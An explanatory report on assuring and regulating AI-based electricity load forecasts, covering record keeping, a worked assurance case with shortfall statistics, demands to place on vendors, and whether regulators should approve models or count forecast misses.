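Six months of records, the minimum for EU users and for some BAL-007 evidence, is too short for judging a forecaster because it would never include both a summer and a winter. Ten years would cover several severe storms. Every quarter, someone can check that the records are complete by picking a random hour from the previous year, rerunning the saved model on the saved inputs and comparing the result with the forecast that was issued. If they differ by more than a few megawatts, something is missing from the records.

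The saved data show what the model did but only partly show why. A developer can rerun the forecast, changing one input at a time (for instance, using last week's temperature), to see how many megawatts each input accounts for. For an investigation, these results are usually more useful than a general description of the model's structure.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case organizes test results around a claim, an argument for why the claim should hold, and the evidence for each step. Without this structure, a reviewer cannot judge from the results whether the system is safe enough. Britain has required such cases from offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster.

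The claim that the day-ahead forecast with its reserve covers 99.5% of hours, for example, needs more exact wording before anyone can test it: *Over a year, in at least 99.5% of hours, actual net load is no higher than the net-load forecast issued at 10 a.m. the day before, plus the upward forecast-error reserve scheduled for that hour.* The claim excludes generator failures because contingency reserve covers them. The argument for the claim has five steps.

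| Step | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The test used only information available at 10 a.m. | Archived inputs with publication times | One input that arrived later |
| The reserve was large enough on past data | Rolling-origin test, with the date and size of every shortfall | Too many shortfall days |
| The operator knows how it performs in extreme weather | Tests on held-out storms and heat waves | A storm error with no plan to cover it |
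| The reserve can reach the load in time | Ramp checks and simulated line failures | Reserve behind a congested line |
| The claim survives a failure of the model | Error record and reserve for each fallback | A fallback that nobody has tested |

**The second step needs a statistical test.** Suppose the operator set the reserve using three years of data and tested it on the next two. Shortfalls occurred in 70 of the 17,520 test hours, or 0.40%, below the permitted 0.5%. If the hours were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would be 0.49%, so the claim would narrowly pass.

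But the 70 shortfalls fell on 14 days, five hours each. If shortfall days occur at random, a true average of about 22 such days in two years would produce 14 or fewer 5% of the time. At five hours a day, 22 days is about 109 hours, or 0.62% of the two years. The evidence therefore supports a claim that 99.3% of hours are free of shortfalls, but not 99.5%. The stronger claim would require no more than ten shortfall days in the test.

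The operator could accept the weaker claim or hold more reserve. A larger reserve needs a test on new data. The year of shadow running can provide that test, and its data alone would support 99.5% if there were no more than three shortfall days.

**Limits of use** say where the claim stops:

- It applies to next-day decisions based on the 10 a.m. run, and to the whole area. It does not cover single substations or the speed of ramps.
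- It holds for forecast temperatures within the tested range, say 5 to 100°F. Outside it, the operator holds the larger reserve that the storm tests call for.
- It lapses when a fallback model takes over, until the fallback's own reserve is in place.
- It lapses when a large new customer connects, until the forecast includes the site.

**Monitoring** connects the case to daily operations. The morning check on bias and coverage also counts shortfall hours and shortfall days, and the running totals go into the case. The claim is revised if the evidence changes.

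**Each responsibility needs a named person.** The head of forecasting maintains the evidence. The head of operations signs the claim and accepts the remaining risk. A reviewer from outside both teams tries to refute each step and records any objections, including those the head of operations overrules. The shift supervisor can suspend the model at night without anyone's approval.

**Conditions for withdrawal** should be in the case before the model enters service:

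- Six shortfall days within 90 days. If the true rate were 0.5%, with five-hour shortfalls on random days, this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.
- One shortfall that also used up contingency reserve.
- A change to the model or its weather supplier without a repeat of the fixed tests.
- A gap of more than a day in the records.

Withdrawal means switching to the fallback forecast, with its larger reserve, and then reviewing the cause of the shortfalls. A heat wave can produce six shortfall days in a row, so the review may conclude that the model was sound and the weather exceptional. The review should still be done, because operators need a reason to trust the model in the next heat wave.

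### What to demand from a vendor

An operator that buys its forecasts remains responsible for the result. After Winter Storm Elliott, ERCOT and its software supplier disagreed in public about what had caused the holiday error, and contract terms on testing and records could have made that dispute easier to settle. A buyer should ask for:

1. **A test on the buyer's own grid**, with archived weather forecasts and the operator's issue times. The vendor should hand over every hourly forecast, not only the average error.
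2. **The dates and sources of the training data.** If the vendor will not disclose them, the buyer should count only results from after the model's release.
3. **Notice of every change**, with old and new forecasts for a fixed set of storms and holidays, and the right to keep the old version running until the new one passes.
4. **Inputs, raw forecasts and logs** in a format that the buyer can store, including after the contract ends.
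5. **Known weaknesses in writing**, such as temperatures beyond the training data, and what the model does when an input is missing.
6. **Deadlines for reporting** security incidents and faults that the vendor finds at other customers.
7. **Limits on the use of the buyer's data**, including whether the vendor may train models for others on it.

An opinion article in Utility Dive on AI for monitoring computer networks suggests asking vendors whether they can produce a complete audit trail for any decision from the past three years. Someone buying a forecasting system can test this by naming a date and checking the records the vendor produces. EE Power's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove*, written by an industry contributor, lists similar evidence for utilities, including data sources, validation results, a version log and an inventory of AI systems.

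Vendors may refuse to reveal how the model works, often with good reason. The buyer can accept this if it has the inputs, the outputs and the right to rerun the model on days it chooses, but it should not accept a vendor that withholds those as well.

### Should regulators approve the model itself?

NERC's approach is based on the view that operators should be responsible for the result and choose their own tools. This is more practical than requiring regulators to approve models. ERCOT retrains its models for flexible loads every day, and no regulator could approve new versions that often. Slow approvals would also delay repairs, and an operator with an approved model could blame the regulator if the model failed. Few regulators employ people who could judge a neural network better than the staff who run it.

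Outcome rules reveal problems late. The balancing standards average over a year or allow 30 minutes to recover, and large reserves can hide a model that is getting worse. The rare storm that exposes the model may also bring so many generator failures that nobody can tell how much the forecast contributed. Outcome rules also apply to each operator separately. If several neighbors use the same vendor or the same pretrained model, they may all forecast too low on the same morning, when none of them has power to spare. Silverstein has called for an accuracy standard in extreme weather, and an Australian consumer group has demanded regular reviews of forecast models, because both are dissatisfied with relying on outcomes alone.

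Under the international Basel rules, a bank that uses its own model of trading losses must count the days when losses exceed the model's 99% limit. Two or three such days in 250 are normal. Up to four have no consequence, five to nine can raise the capital the bank must hold, and ten or more create a presumption that the model is faulty. A grid regulator could similarly have operators report their shortfall days and raise the required reserve as the count rises. The regulator would then detect a deteriorating model on ordinary days, before a storm, without needing to understand how the model works.

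Counting misses does not test a model in conditions that have not occurred, so operators would also have to file their storm tests and assurance cases. For forecasts that people use to make decisions, this would be a better rule than either the present one or full approval. Software that sends commands to equipment is different because a fault can take effect before anyone has counted a miss. EE Power's contributor would require human authority over any action that changes the state of the grid, with a tamper-proof record. Operators cannot approve every four-second adjustment by hand, so for those actions the requirement would have to mean approving the limits in advance. A regulator could reasonably share that task, since a fixed guard is far simpler to inspect than the model behind it.
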